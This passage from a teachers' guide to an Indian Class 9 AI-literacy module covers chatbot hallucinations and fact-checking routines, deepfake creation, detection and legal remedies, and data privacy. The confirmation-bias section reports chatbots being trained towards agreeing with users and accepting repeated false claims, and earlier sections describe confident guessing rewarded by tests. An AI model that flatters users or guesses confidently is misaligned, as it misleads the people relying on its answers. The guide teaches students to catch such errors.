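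Text generation needs its own activity. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 first-year students on a computing course at a Finnish university trained small language models in a web browser and watched the output change during training. Before and after the activity, they explained in writing how such models work. The exercise might need simplifying for Class 9.

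The phone keyboard from Unit 1 is an easier place to start. A student can type "Yesterday my teacher" and tap the middle suggestion twenty times. The keyboard adds a likely word each time, and the result often reads like a sentence at first but then drifts into nonsense. A chatbot's model is far larger and uses much more of the preceding text, so its replies usually stay coherent, whether or not they are true.

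## Checking what an AI system says

In Unit 3, students study false statements that an AI system presents as fact, which researchers call "hallucinations." Written hallucinations often have no visible sign of error, so students need the unit's five-step routine most for written answers.

### Why fluent answers can be false

Almost every sentence in a language model's training text follows the rules of spelling and grammar, so the model rarely breaks them. A person's birthday follows no such rule, so if the training text mentions it once or not at all, the model can't work it out from the rest of the text. But the model has learned what a birthday looks like, so it can still produce a date.

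In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They also proved that training on error-free text would not solve the problem. After the first stage of training, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong should be at least as large as the share that appears exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is of a species she has seen only once, about one in five of her next sightings should be of a species new to her.

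Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but they measure progress with tests that reward guessing. Most give a mark for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

Indian students know another way of marking from JEE and NEET, the engineering and medical entrance examinations, which deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want AI tests to do the same and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. A small penalty discourages guessing much less. NEET gives four marks for a correct answer and deducts one for a wrong one,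 so a blind guess among four options still gains a quarter of a mark on average.

People who rate a model's answers during training can make the problem worse. They often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to research cited in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Researchers disagree about whether developers could ever eliminate hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. However, few people would want to use such a limited program as a chatbot.

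### How often current systems are wrong

The best models are now much more likely to be right than wrong on hard factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test launched in October 2026, covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A version of Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, at 68%. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

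That 4% covers only the questions a model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, when it could have declined or given a partial answer. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it would give wrong answers to about two of the other 40, and with a rate of 50%, it would give wrong answers to 20.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best model's net score was just above 0 on an earlier version of the test, where 0 means as many right answers as wrong. The best net score is now 54, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

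Everyday questions cause different errors, often because the facts have changed. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but some changed from day to day. In mid-September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini miscounted the migrants who had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year. It took the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August.

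Some widely quoted error rates are much higher. Kurir's *Testirali su 5 popularnih četbotova, jedan se posebno obrukao* reports on two of them:

- In a study in the medical journal BMJ Open, researchers put health questions to five chatbots and judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic. They found serious faults in 19.6%.
- In a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists checked more than 3,000 answers about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one serious problem in 45% of them.

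Neither figure means that about half of the answers were false. In the news study, missing or misleading sources counted as problems, and about a fifth of the answers had serious accuracy problems. Both studies predate this autumn's models. A teacher who quotes these numbers should say what the chatbots were asked to do and when.

### The Hallucination Hunt

Hindustan Times reports that in the "Hallucination Hunt", students question an AI assistant about a subject they already know well. This is sensible because a beginner usually can't tell a false answer from a true one. A student who has played kabaddi for years may notice a wrong rule that the rest of the class would believe.

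A good model may make no visible mistake during the lesson. If it gets 2% of the students' questions wrong and each pair of students asks ten, the chance that a pair sees no error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In a class of 20 pairs, about 16 would see no errors and might conclude that they can trust the assistant.

Ten correct answers are weak evidence that an assistant is reliable, since one that gets a quarter of such questions wrong would still answer all ten correctly about 6% of the time. The class will learn more by combining its results on the board, because an assistant with a 2% error rate should make about four errors in 200 questions.

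Students are more likely to find errors if they ask about the school's first principal or a village festival than about a famous cricketer, because facts about the cricketer appear in the training text thousands of times. They can check answers about local subjects with someone who knows. If the assistant replies that it doesn't know, they should count that in its favour.

Teachers can also begin with a known error. In "Hallucination Detective", a 90-minute lesson in AI for Education's *Introduction to AI for Students*, students study a real case before they test a chatbot. One suitable case comes from Kalai and colleagues, who asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all false. A teacher can print these answers so that the class sees an error even if the chatbot makes none during the lesson or the school has no device.

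### The five checks

The module's five checks are source, claim type, comparison, pause and confidence. Hindustan Times lists them without defining them, so the descriptions below are one reasonable interpretation.

For the source check, the student finds out where a claim comes from, opens the page and checks whether it supports the claim. This catches invented references, which turned up in the BMJ Open study, and real references that don't support the claim. If the answer has no source, the student can ask for one, but a chatbot can make up sources as well as facts.

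Next, the student decides whether the claim is a settled fact, a rule that can change, a prediction or an opinion. This helps the student spot opinions presented as facts and answers that may be out of date. Sorting claims also saves time, because not every sentence needs the same care. In *How Should Students Fact-Check AI?*, Ross (2026) recommends extra care with exact statistics, quotations, dates and obscure studies.

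For the comparison, the student looks for the same claim in an independent source, such as a textbook, an official website or a newspaper. This can catch an error even when it comes from the chatbot's own source. A second chatbot, or the AI summary that many search engines show above their results, is a weaker comparison because it may have learned from much of the same text. Asking the first chatbot the same question again can expose a guess, as it did with Kalai's birthday, but the chatbot may also give the same wrong answer each time.

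Pausing means waiting before acting on an answer or forwarding it, and thinking about what would happen if it were wrong. This gives the student time to make the other checks when a mistake could hurt someone. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* describes three hikers in California who planned a mountain trip with Gemini and had to be rescued. According to the county sheriff, Gemini had recommended much less food and water than they needed, though it is unclear how far its advice was to blame.

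Finally, the student decides how confident she is and says so when she passes the answer on. This helps her notice when her certainty comes from the chatbot's tone. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said chatbots gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. "I found this in one newspaper but couldn't confirm it" is more useful to a classmate than the claim alone.

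### Checking a false answer

Suppose a Class 9 student asks a chatbot in November 2026 whether she has to study the NCERT module. It replies, "Yes. A CBSE circular of April 2026 makes the module compulsory for Class 9 this session, and your school will assess it for 20 marks." This answer is invented, but a chatbot that relied on old pages could easily produce a similar one.

She checks the source first. The circular exists, and it says that NCERT will provide modules for Classes 9 to 12, for schools to assess internally. It doesn't mention marks, so she crosses out the 20. A student who stopped here would still believe the rest of the answer.

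She should be suspicious of this type of claim, because a board can change a rule in the middle of a session. She now knows to look for something newer than April. For comparison, she searches for recent news about CBSE and Class 9 and finds the circular of 29 October that removed the modules, which shows that the chatbot's answer was out of date.

She had been about to post it in the class group, where 40 families might have read it. Because she paused, she can post the correction instead. She can be very confident that Class 9 students don't have to study the module this session, but she should be much less confident about Class 10, since CBSE's documents are unclear there.

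In this example, the comparison was the most useful check. This will often be true when an answer is out of date, because an old source may fully support it.

### Confirmation bias

The module warns students that they are less likely to check an answer that agrees with what they already believe, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. As a result, according to a passage quoted in The Tribune, their beliefs survive "because they are familiar, not because they are true".

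In the CBSE example, students needed to make the same checks whether or not they wanted to take the module. A student who hoped to avoid it would probably have looked for a newer circular, while one who was looking forward to it might have accepted the first answer.

Chatbots can strengthen this bias by agreeing with the user. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. Training can therefore push a model towards agreement. Financial Express describes a study in Scientific Reports in which researchers repeated 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", to chatbots. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first, but after 50 repetitions in the same chat it accepted 18. The seven models tested had rates of agreement with false statements from about 0.08% to 12.3%. All seven are now old, and the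 newer ones among them did much better than GPT-3.5.

Students can reduce the problem by asking neutral questions. "Why is homework useless?" invites a list of reasons, while "What is the evidence on whether homework helps?" leaves room for either answer. They can also ask for the best argument against their own view and check it as carefully as the arguments for it.

### Do such lessons work?

The best evidence from India is a randomised trial in Bihar, one of the country's poorest states. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages joined a course run with a state government agency. The researchers randomly assigned each village to lessons on misinformation or lessons in conversational English.

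The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students learned to judge sources, verify claims and decide what to share. They also role-played politely disagreeing with a parent who had passed on a false claim. All the main examples were about health.

Soon after the course, students rated the accuracy of eight health stories, half of them false. Only two had come up in class. Students from the villages with misinformation lessons were better at telling true stories from false ones by 0.32 standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. Amar and colleagues estimate that, overall, the programme moved the median student from the 50th to the 61st percentile of the comparison group. The gain is moderate, but earlier media-literacy trials in poorer countries, which usually tested a single short session, had mostly found no effect.

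About four months later, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students. The gain on health stories was still 0.26 standard deviations, and the gain on political stories, which the course had avoided, was 0.31. The students had evidently learned something more general than a list of false health claims.

The second session covered confirmation bias, but by the end the students did no better than the comparison group on questions about bias in people and the media. They had become better at judging stories without remembering the theory. This supports NCERT's decision to treat the module as a set of habits and suggests that teachers shouldn't spend much time on the definition of confirmation bias.

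NCERT's module may not do as well as the Bihar course. The Bihar teachers were specially recruited and trained, and they came from a different pool from the English teachers, so some of the gain may be due to better teaching. The course also included about six hours on misinformation, spread over more than three months. If NCERT's 20 hours are divided equally among its five units, Unit 3 gets four hours, and deepfakes take up part of that time. Badrinathan told the journalist Chana Schoenberger that a follow-up study in Brazilian public schools would compare two ways of teaching media literacy.

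The comparison check resembles lateral reading, a habit researchers observed in professional fact-checkers. When fact-checkers reach an unfamiliar website, they soon leave it and open new tabs to see what others say about it, while many other readers stay on the page and judge it by its appearance. Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested lessons in this habit in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022). The study covered 499 students in an American school district, and compared those whose teachers taught six 50-minute lessons with those in matched classes. Students who had the lessons improved significantly at judging whether online material was credible. The researchers didn't assign classes at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Bihar trial.

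A randomised trial with Indian students online would be more directly useful to NCERT. Loyalka (2023) registered one, *Testing Digital Literacy Interventions for Improving the Ability to Spot Misinformation Online*, which was to include about 5,000 young people in 400 classrooms.

### From news stories to chatbot answers

None of these trials tested whether students could spot errors in a chatbot's answers. The gain on political news in Bihar is encouraging because it shows students can apply these habits to a new subject. Looking for the source and waiting before sharing should also help with chatbots.

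Other parts of the lessons will probably transfer less well. The Bihar students learned to be wary of emotional language, but a chatbot can give a false answer in the calm tone of a textbook. Lateral reading also has to change a little. A student can check a website by looking up its owner's reputation, but a chatbot may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so the student has to look up the claim itself or the source the chatbot names.

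The share of false claims also differs, since half of the stories in the Bihar test were false but most chatbot answers to everyday questions are true. A student who doubted 80% of false claims and, by mistake, 10% of true ones would doubt 40 false claims and 5 true ones if 50 claims out of 100 were false. If only 10 were false, she would doubt 8 false claims and 9 true ones, so more than half of her doubts would be mistaken. A student who doubts a chatbot's answer should therefore check another source before rejecting it.

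## Recognising deepfakes and responding to them

Unit 3 also covers deepfakes. The Tribune reports that the module describes two kinds. In the first, someone places a person's face on another body without consent. This can happen to anyone, but the targets are overwhelmingly women and girls. The module states that "the harm is real, even though the image is fake". In the second, someone fabricates audio or video of a public figure, which can spread and do damage before anyone checks it.

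Students need different skills to recognise a deepfake and to respond to one. A student who sees a shocking clip of a politician has to find out whether it is real. A girl whose face appears on a naked body already knows the picture is fake and needs people to stop sharing it.

### How deepfakes are made

An early method of swapping faces in a video used a program with two parts. The encoder reduced a face to a short list of numbers that captured its expression, angle and lighting. The decoder learned to redraw one person's face from such a list. To put Ravi's face on an actor, the maker ran the actor's video through the encoder and gave the numbers to Ravi's decoder, which drew Ravi with the actor's expressions. Training Ravi's decoder took hundreds of pictures of him. Newer tools have already been trained on many faces, so a single clear photo, such as a profile picture, can be enough.

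Generated video needs no original footage. Developers add random specks, called noise, to real clips and train a program to remove them. To make a new clip, the program starts with pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a written description or a photo. Because the program draws the whole scene, the clip has no join between a false face and a real neck.

Voice cloning also starts with a recording, sometimes only a few seconds long. A program turns the recording into numbers that describe the speaker's voice, and a speech generator uses those numbers to read out any text in that voice.

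### Looking for flaws

In one exercise, students examine synthetic media for inconsistencies, according to Hindustan Times. They might look for shadows that fall in different directions, an earring that disappears when the head turns, meaningless letters on a shop sign, or lips that don't match the words. A class without devices could do much of this with printed pictures, though it couldn't check whether lips match the words.

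Such flaws are becoming less reliable clues because developers keep removing them. In 2018 researchers noticed that people in deepfake videos rarely blinked, probably because most photos used in training showed open eyes. Newer deepfakes soon blinked normally. Some detection software then looked for the tiny changes in skin colour that each heartbeat causes, on the assumption that a fake face had no pulse. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (Seibold et al., 2025) found that a face swap can carry over the pulse of the person in the original video.

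Messaging apps make fakes harder to spot because they compress videos, which blurs the small details that might expose a fake and can leave blocky patches on a genuine face. Beauty filters also give real people unnaturally smooth skin. A six-fingered hand is still good evidence that a picture is fake, but a picture with normal hands may also be fake.

### How well people spot deepfakes

People are barely better than chance at recognising deepfakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a margin of error that included 50%, the score expected from guessing. Accuracy was 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio, but these figures are even less certain.

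Help raised the average to about 65%. It included training with feedback, advice from AI software and a technique that exaggerates the distortions in a fake face. Of these, a teacher can easily provide only the training.

A more recent experiment, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray et al., 2025), tested a lesson of about five minutes on common errors in generated faces, such as odd hair and the wrong number of teeth. Among people with ordinary face-recognition ability, those who took the lesson identified 51% of the fake faces, compared with 31% for those who didn't. Among people with exceptional ability, the figures were 64% and 41%. The lesson helped, but ordinary participants who took it still missed about half of the fakes. The tips may also help less with current generators, because the faces in the study came from an older type.

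AI-generated voices are also hard to recognise. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington et al., 2025), listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. When they heard a person's real voice and its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

These results suggest that NCERT's exercise will do more to show students how convincing fakes are than to make them good at spotting them. A teacher could ask everyone to write down "real" or "fake", and how sure they are, before revealing the answers. If the class gets about half right, students will have a good reason to use another method.

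### An invented example with 1,000 clips

Even a student with a much better eye for flaws would often be wrong when she called a clip fake, because most clips are genuine. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 clips she sees are fake. If she catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 20% of the genuine clips, she will flag 16 fakes and 196 genuine clips.

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
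| Fake clips | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Genuine clips | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| All clips | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 clips she flags (about 7.5%) are fake. If she told her friends that all 212 were deepfakes, she would be wrong about 196 of them.

The classroom exercise could hide this problem if half of its clips were fake, like half of the stories in the Bihar test. Then 80% of her flags would be right, and she would leave the lesson far too confident in her ability to spot fakes. If only 20 of 1,000 clips were fake, she would have to wrongly flag fewer than 16 of the 980 genuine clips, or about 1.6%, for most of her flags to be right.

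The same arithmetic applies to detection software. A program that wrongly flags even a small share of genuine clips will produce many false alarms if a platform runs it on everything people upload. The government has backed several Indian tools, including a framework called Saakshya ("evidence") from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, and a system from IIT Kharagpur that detects cloned voices in real time, according to Zee News' *गूगल, मेटा और X की बढ़ीं मुश्किलें!*.

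Now suppose the student checks where the 212 flagged clips came from. She searches for a still picture from each one, looks for the earliest copy and the full-length version, and sees whether a reliable news organisation has reported the same event. The module's source and comparison checks cover much of this. She finds a trustworthy original for 147 of the 196 genuine clips, and the unaltered video used to make the fake for 12 of the 16 fakes. She still can't tell whether the other 53 clips are genuine.

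These numbers are invented too, and a less careful search would produce some mistakes. But the method gives her evidence she can show other people, and "I don't know" is a useful result because she can decline to forward those 53 clips.

Tracing 212 clips at five minutes each would take almost 18 hours. It makes more sense to trace only the clips she wants to share or act on, whether or not they look odd, because four of the fakes looked fine to her. Ten such clips would take less than an hour.

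Checking the origin also catches genuine footage with a false caption, such as a video of an old flood presented as today's. Such footage shows no signs of editing because nobody altered it. The Indian government evidently sees misleading dates as a problem too. In an advisory, it asked streaming services and news sites to time-stamp their visuals, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

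A private message usually has no published original to compare it with. If a student gets a voice note in which her uncle seems to ask urgently for money, she should call him on the number she already has.

### Labels and provenance records

Labels could save students some of this work. Since 20 February 2026, Indian rules have required online services that help people make or spread realistic synthetic media to label it prominently. Where technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent metadata (information stored with the picture or sound) and a unique identifier for the system that made or changed it, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content takedown timelines reduced*. DW reports that platforms must not let anyone suppress or remove the labels.

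Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the upload if it is synthetic, as the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *Who Must Label AI-Generated Content In India?* (2026) explains. A student who posts a realistic AI video should therefore expect this question and answer it honestly. The rules exclude routine editing, so she doesn't have to declare that she brightened a photo, removed background noise or added subtitles.

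Metadata of this kind is one form of provenance record, which describes where a file came from. Under an industry standard called Content Credentials, a camera or editing program can record who or what made a picture and how it was changed, then add a digital signature. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches. The record can show that a picture came from a particular newspaper's camera, but it can't show whether the scene was staged.

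These records are easy to lose. A screenshot or a video filmed from someone else's screen is a new file without the old metadata. Many apps remove metadata when they compress an upload, and anyone can crop out a visible label. Some AI companies also hide a pattern in the picture or sound, which survives more of these changes but not all of them. A person who runs freely available software on a home computer may never add a label. Students can treat an "AI-generated" label as good evidence that a clip is synthetic, but a missing label is not evidence that it is real.

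The government has found that platforms often follow the labelling rule poorly. An official quoted in Mint's *Disappointed by compliance to AI rules, Meity proposes 'continuous' watermarks* said that labels in videos mostly appeared for "only a fraction of a second" and that those on photos could be nearly invisible. Hindustan Times' *Govt proposes always-on labels for AI content* (2026) reports that a first draft of the rules required a label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped this requirement after platforms objected.

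On 21 April 2026 the information technology ministry proposed that labels stay on screen throughout a clip. Hindustan Times' *Always-on, unmissable labels* gives the example of a five-minute video labelled for only the first five seconds. A viewer who joins after two minutes would never see the label. The proposal does not seem to have become law. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports that an official said in August that the ministry might go ahead separately with a different proposal, on platforms' duty to follow its advisories. On 30 November King Stubb & Kasiva still described the requirement as "prominent" labelling.

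A warning label may not undo a deepfake's effect, even if everyone sees it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many who had read a warning that the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. This supports the module's point about harm, since classmates who know that a picture is fake may still treat its target differently.

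### Sexual deepfakes of minors

In an 11-country study by UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol, at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF published this estimate in February 2026. In some countries, the figure was one child in 25, or about one in a typical classroom. The study did not include India.

India has no comparable national survey. In 2022, police recorded 1,171 cases of publishing or transmitting sexual material depicting children, according to the National Crime Records Bureau. That figure is old, includes material made without AI and leaves out unreported cases. The Rati Foundation, an Indian charity that runs a helpline for victims of online abuse, said in 2025 that about a tenth of its cases involved images altered with AI. Its callers include adults and are not a representative sample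 of Indians. Neither figure therefore shows how common the problem is in Indian schools.

For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People*, the child-safety organisation Thorn (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States. About one in eight knew someone who had been a target of deepfake nudes, and one in 17 had been a target themselves. While 62% of all participants said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, only 34% of victims had done so.

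The number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse is also rising quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

### What the law adds to the module's advice

The module advises students targeted by a deepfake to turn to a trusted adult. Indian law gives them further options, several of which work quickly.

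The most useful is a deadline for platforms. According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a government-backed guide, platforms must act within these times:

| Who asks | What the complaint or order concerns | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed (altered) image | 2 hours |
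| A court or an authorised government officer | Unlawful content | 3 hours |
| A user | Certain other requests to remove prohibited content | 36 hours |
| A user | Other complaints | 7 days |

The two-hour limit used to be 24 hours, and the three-hour limit used to be 36, as Aryan (2026) reported in Business Standard. A student doesn't need a court order to use the two-hour rule. She doesn't have to prove the picture is fake, because the rule covers both genuine and altered nude pictures. A parent or another person can complain for her.

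Labelling does not make a sexual deepfake acceptable. AI services must use technical measures to stop people from making or spreading sexual material involving children or intimate images of anyone who has not consented, according to Mondaq's *Safe harbour and AI the 2026 intermediary guidelines amendment*. Zee News reports that a platform that breaks the rules can lose its "safe harbour", its protection against lawsuits over what users post.

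*India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, criticised the rules shortly before they took effect. One difficulty is that a deadline of two or three hours leaves little time for a person to judge a complaint, so a cautious platform may also remove satire or genuine evidence. When the complaint is about sexual images of a child, this risk is a much smaller concern than leaving the images online.

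The rules apply mainly to companies. People who make or share sexual deepfakes of anyone under 18 can face criminal charges under two older laws:

- The Protection of Children from Sexual Offences (POCSO) Act, 2012, covers computer-generated images that look like a real child, and altered images that appear to show a child. Parliament added this definition in 2019. The Act protects boys and girls equally.
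- Section 67B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, covers creating, downloading and sharing sexually explicit material that depicts children. A first conviction can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 1 million rupees.

A student who makes such a picture of a classmate "as a joke", or a friend who forwards it, may therefore have committed a serious offence. Cases against under-18s go to a Juvenile Justice Board rather than an ordinary criminal court. The DPDP Act, which students meet in Unit 4, covers how organisations handle personal data and is much less useful in an emergency like this.

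### What a targeted student can do

Of the steps below, only telling a trusted adult comes from press accounts of the module. The others come from Indian law and public services. The order can change if the picture is spreading fast.

1. **Tell a trusted adult.** This could be a parent, a teacher or a school counsellor. The student did nothing wrong, even if she posted the original photo herself. An adult can make the reports, so that she doesn't have to keep looking at the picture. She should know that adults who learn of an offence under the POCSO Act must report it to the police, so a teacher can't promise to keep it secret.

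2. **Keep evidence.** She should note the link, the account name, the date and the time, and take screenshots of the profile and of any threats. She should not copy the sexual image or send it to friends as proof, because every copy can spread further and possessing or sharing it can itself be an offence. If it arrived in a chat, she can leave the chat undeleted and ask the police how to preserve it.

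3. **Report it to the platform.** The complaint should say that the image shows nudity or is an altered picture, and that the person in it is under 18. These details help the platform apply the two-hour limit. When a platform removes unlawful synthetic content or suspends the account behind it, it has to preserve evidence such as logs, according to Vikaspedia, so quick removal should not ruin a police case. If the platform refuses, she or her parents can appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee within 30 days.

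4. **Report it to the cybercrime service.** The National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal has a section for crimes against women and children, which also accepts anonymous reports. A named complaint is easier to follow up. The cybercrime helpline is 1930, the children's helpline is 1098, and the emergency number is 112. The family can also go to any police station.

In November 2025, the government published a procedure for removing intimate images shared without consent. According to Digital India, the government's technology programme, the procedure followed a Madras High Court order and was meant to give victims clear steps for swift removal. The Press Information Bureau (2025) said it would help people, especially women, "reclaim control over their digital identities". The two-hour limit came later, so families should rely on that deadline.

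Removing one post doesn't remove every copy. Take It Down, a free international service for pictures taken or made when the person was under 18, can help find the others. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the image on the student's own phone, without uploading the image, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to look for copies. It can miss cropped or edited copies, and it can't search private encrypted chats.

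If someone demands money or more pictures, the student should send neither, because people who get what they ask for often ask again. The student should save the messages for the police.

Classmates can do a lot to limit the damage in those private chats, which the platform may not be able to see. They should not forward the picture or ask others for it, and they should tell an adult even if the targeted student has not yet found out.

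## Personal data, consent and fairness

Unit 4 covers the information students give to apps and AI tools, as well as AI systems that make more mistakes with some people than with others. It also introduces the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act, 2023, although most of the Act will not take effect until May 2027.

### Reading a privacy policy

A privacy policy explains how a company handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. According to Hindustan Times, students in one activity look up the policy of an app they use and try to find out what data the app collects, why, with whom the company shares the data, how long it keeps the data, and how a user can delete it.

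Few students will read a whole policy, but they can use these questions to search it for words such as "share", "retain" and "delete". The table applies the questions to an invented policy for a homework chatbot. Real policies often contain similar phrases.

| Question | The invented policy | What a student might notice |
|---|---|---|
| What does it collect? | "Your name, phone number, chats, photos and location" | A chatbot doesn't need her location to explain algebra |
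| Why? | "To provide and improve our services" | "Improve" may include training new AI models on her chats |
| Who else gets the data? | "Trusted partners" | The policy doesn't name them |
| How long does the company keep it? | "As long as necessary" | This sets no limit |
| How can she delete it? | "Write to our support team" | Removing the app from her phone won't delete her data |

The reason for collecting data matters particularly with a chatbot. If the company uses a student's chats to train a new model, the chats help set the model's adjustable numbers, and deleting them later doesn't change those numbers back. Many chatbots have a setting that keeps new chats out of training, and it is best to find it before the first conversation. Even with this setting on, the company will usually store the chats for a time.

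Even a clear deletion policy can have exceptions. In 2025, OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. That May, a US court ordered it to preserve such conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, and the order stayed in force for several months.

A student who dislikes the answers can choose another app, unless her school requires this one. Either way, she can limit what she types.

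### What students should never enter

The module warns students not to enter certain information into AI tools, Hindustan Times reports:

- **Aadhaar numbers.** Aadhaar is India's national identity system. Each person's 12-digit number is linked to a photo and, except for young children, fingerprints and iris scans. People use it to open bank accounts and receive government benefits.
- **PAN numbers.** A Permanent Account Number has ten letters and digits and comes from the income tax department. It connects a person's tax records with bank accounts and large purchases. Many students don't have one, but their parents probably do.
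- **Passwords and one-time passwords.** A one-time password is a short code that a bank or website sends to a phone to confirm a login or payment. Anyone who gets the code in time may be able to complete the transaction.
- **Personal documents.** A marksheet or passport can contain a full name, date of birth, photo and parents' names on one page.

A fraudster normally needs more than an Aadhaar number to get into an account, but the number can make a fraudulent call more convincing. Its owner also can't simply replace it after a leak, as she could a password.

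Students can usually get the same help without sharing sensitive details. For example, a student who wants to understand a scholarship form can upload it blank and fill it in herself afterwards. When a school or office needs proof of identity, a "masked" Aadhaar, which shows only the last four digits of the number, is often enough.

### Notes that contain classmates' details

Hindustan Times describes another scenario, in which a student wants to upload school notes containing details about others in her class. She may be happy to share her own information, but she can't consent for her classmates.

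Suppose the notes come from a group science project and include this line: "Meera Nair, 9B, missed the osmosis practical because of her asthma. Rohan got 11 out of 40 and needs help." Meera and Rohan let the group write this down so it could plan its work, but they didn't agree to give a company information about Meera's health or Rohan's marks. Because they are under 18, their parents should have a say too.

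The student could replace the names with "Student A" and "Student B", but this might not be enough. If the notes also mention the school and say that Student A captains the girls' football team, many people could identify her. The student should also remove the health details, marks and any phone numbers. If she uploads a photo of the page, she should crop these parts out, because a thin line drawn over a name may leave it readable.

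Starting from the help she wants would be simpler. The prompt "Explain osmosis to a Class 9 student who missed the practical" contains nothing about Meera and will probably get a better answer than the full notes would. She needs to do this before uploading anything, since deleting the file afterwards may not remove every copy.

Rohan's classmate is unlikely to be breaking the DPDP Act, which doesn't apply to data that individuals use for personal or domestic purposes. The module's advice is therefore stricter than the law. This is reasonable, because Rohan would be harmed if his marks became public, whether or not his classmate had broken a law.

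### What is in force in December 2026

The government is bringing the DPDP Act into force in three stages. Vaish Associates' *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 Phase II Commences* (2026), by an Indian law firm, gives the dates:

| Starting date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions and the legal basis for the Data Protection Board, the regulator |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
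| 13 May 2027 | Privacy notices, consent, security, reports of data leaks, people's rights over their data, and protections for children |

A consent manager is a company that runs a platform where people can give, review and withdraw consent for many services. Indian companies worth at least 20 million rupees can now apply to become one, according to The Tribune's *Govt opens registration for consent managers under DPDP Act* (2026). The Data Protection Board will start investigating and penalising companies that misuse personal data in May 2027.

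Some official material makes the law sound further along than it is. PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), an explainer from the government's press office, calls the publication of the rules the "full operationalisation" of the Act. It lists people's rights to see, correct and erase their data, and says that companies must respond within 90 days. A student who read this might think she could already use the Act to demand a reply. She can ask a company to delete her data, and many companies will, but the Act doesn't yet require it.

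The 2026-27 session will end before those rights begin, so a teacher who covers Unit 4 this winter should present them as rights that students will soon have. Until May, the main protection is section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000. It lets people claim compensation if a company's careless security for sensitive data, such as passwords or fingerprints, causes them a loss.

From May, companies will have to answer some of the module's five questions in a separate, plainly worded notice. Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), the notice must list the personal data, state the purpose and explain how to withdraw consent, which must be about as easy as giving it. But the notice doesn't have to cover who else will receive the data or how long the company will keep it, so students will still have to look in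 the privacy policy for those answers.

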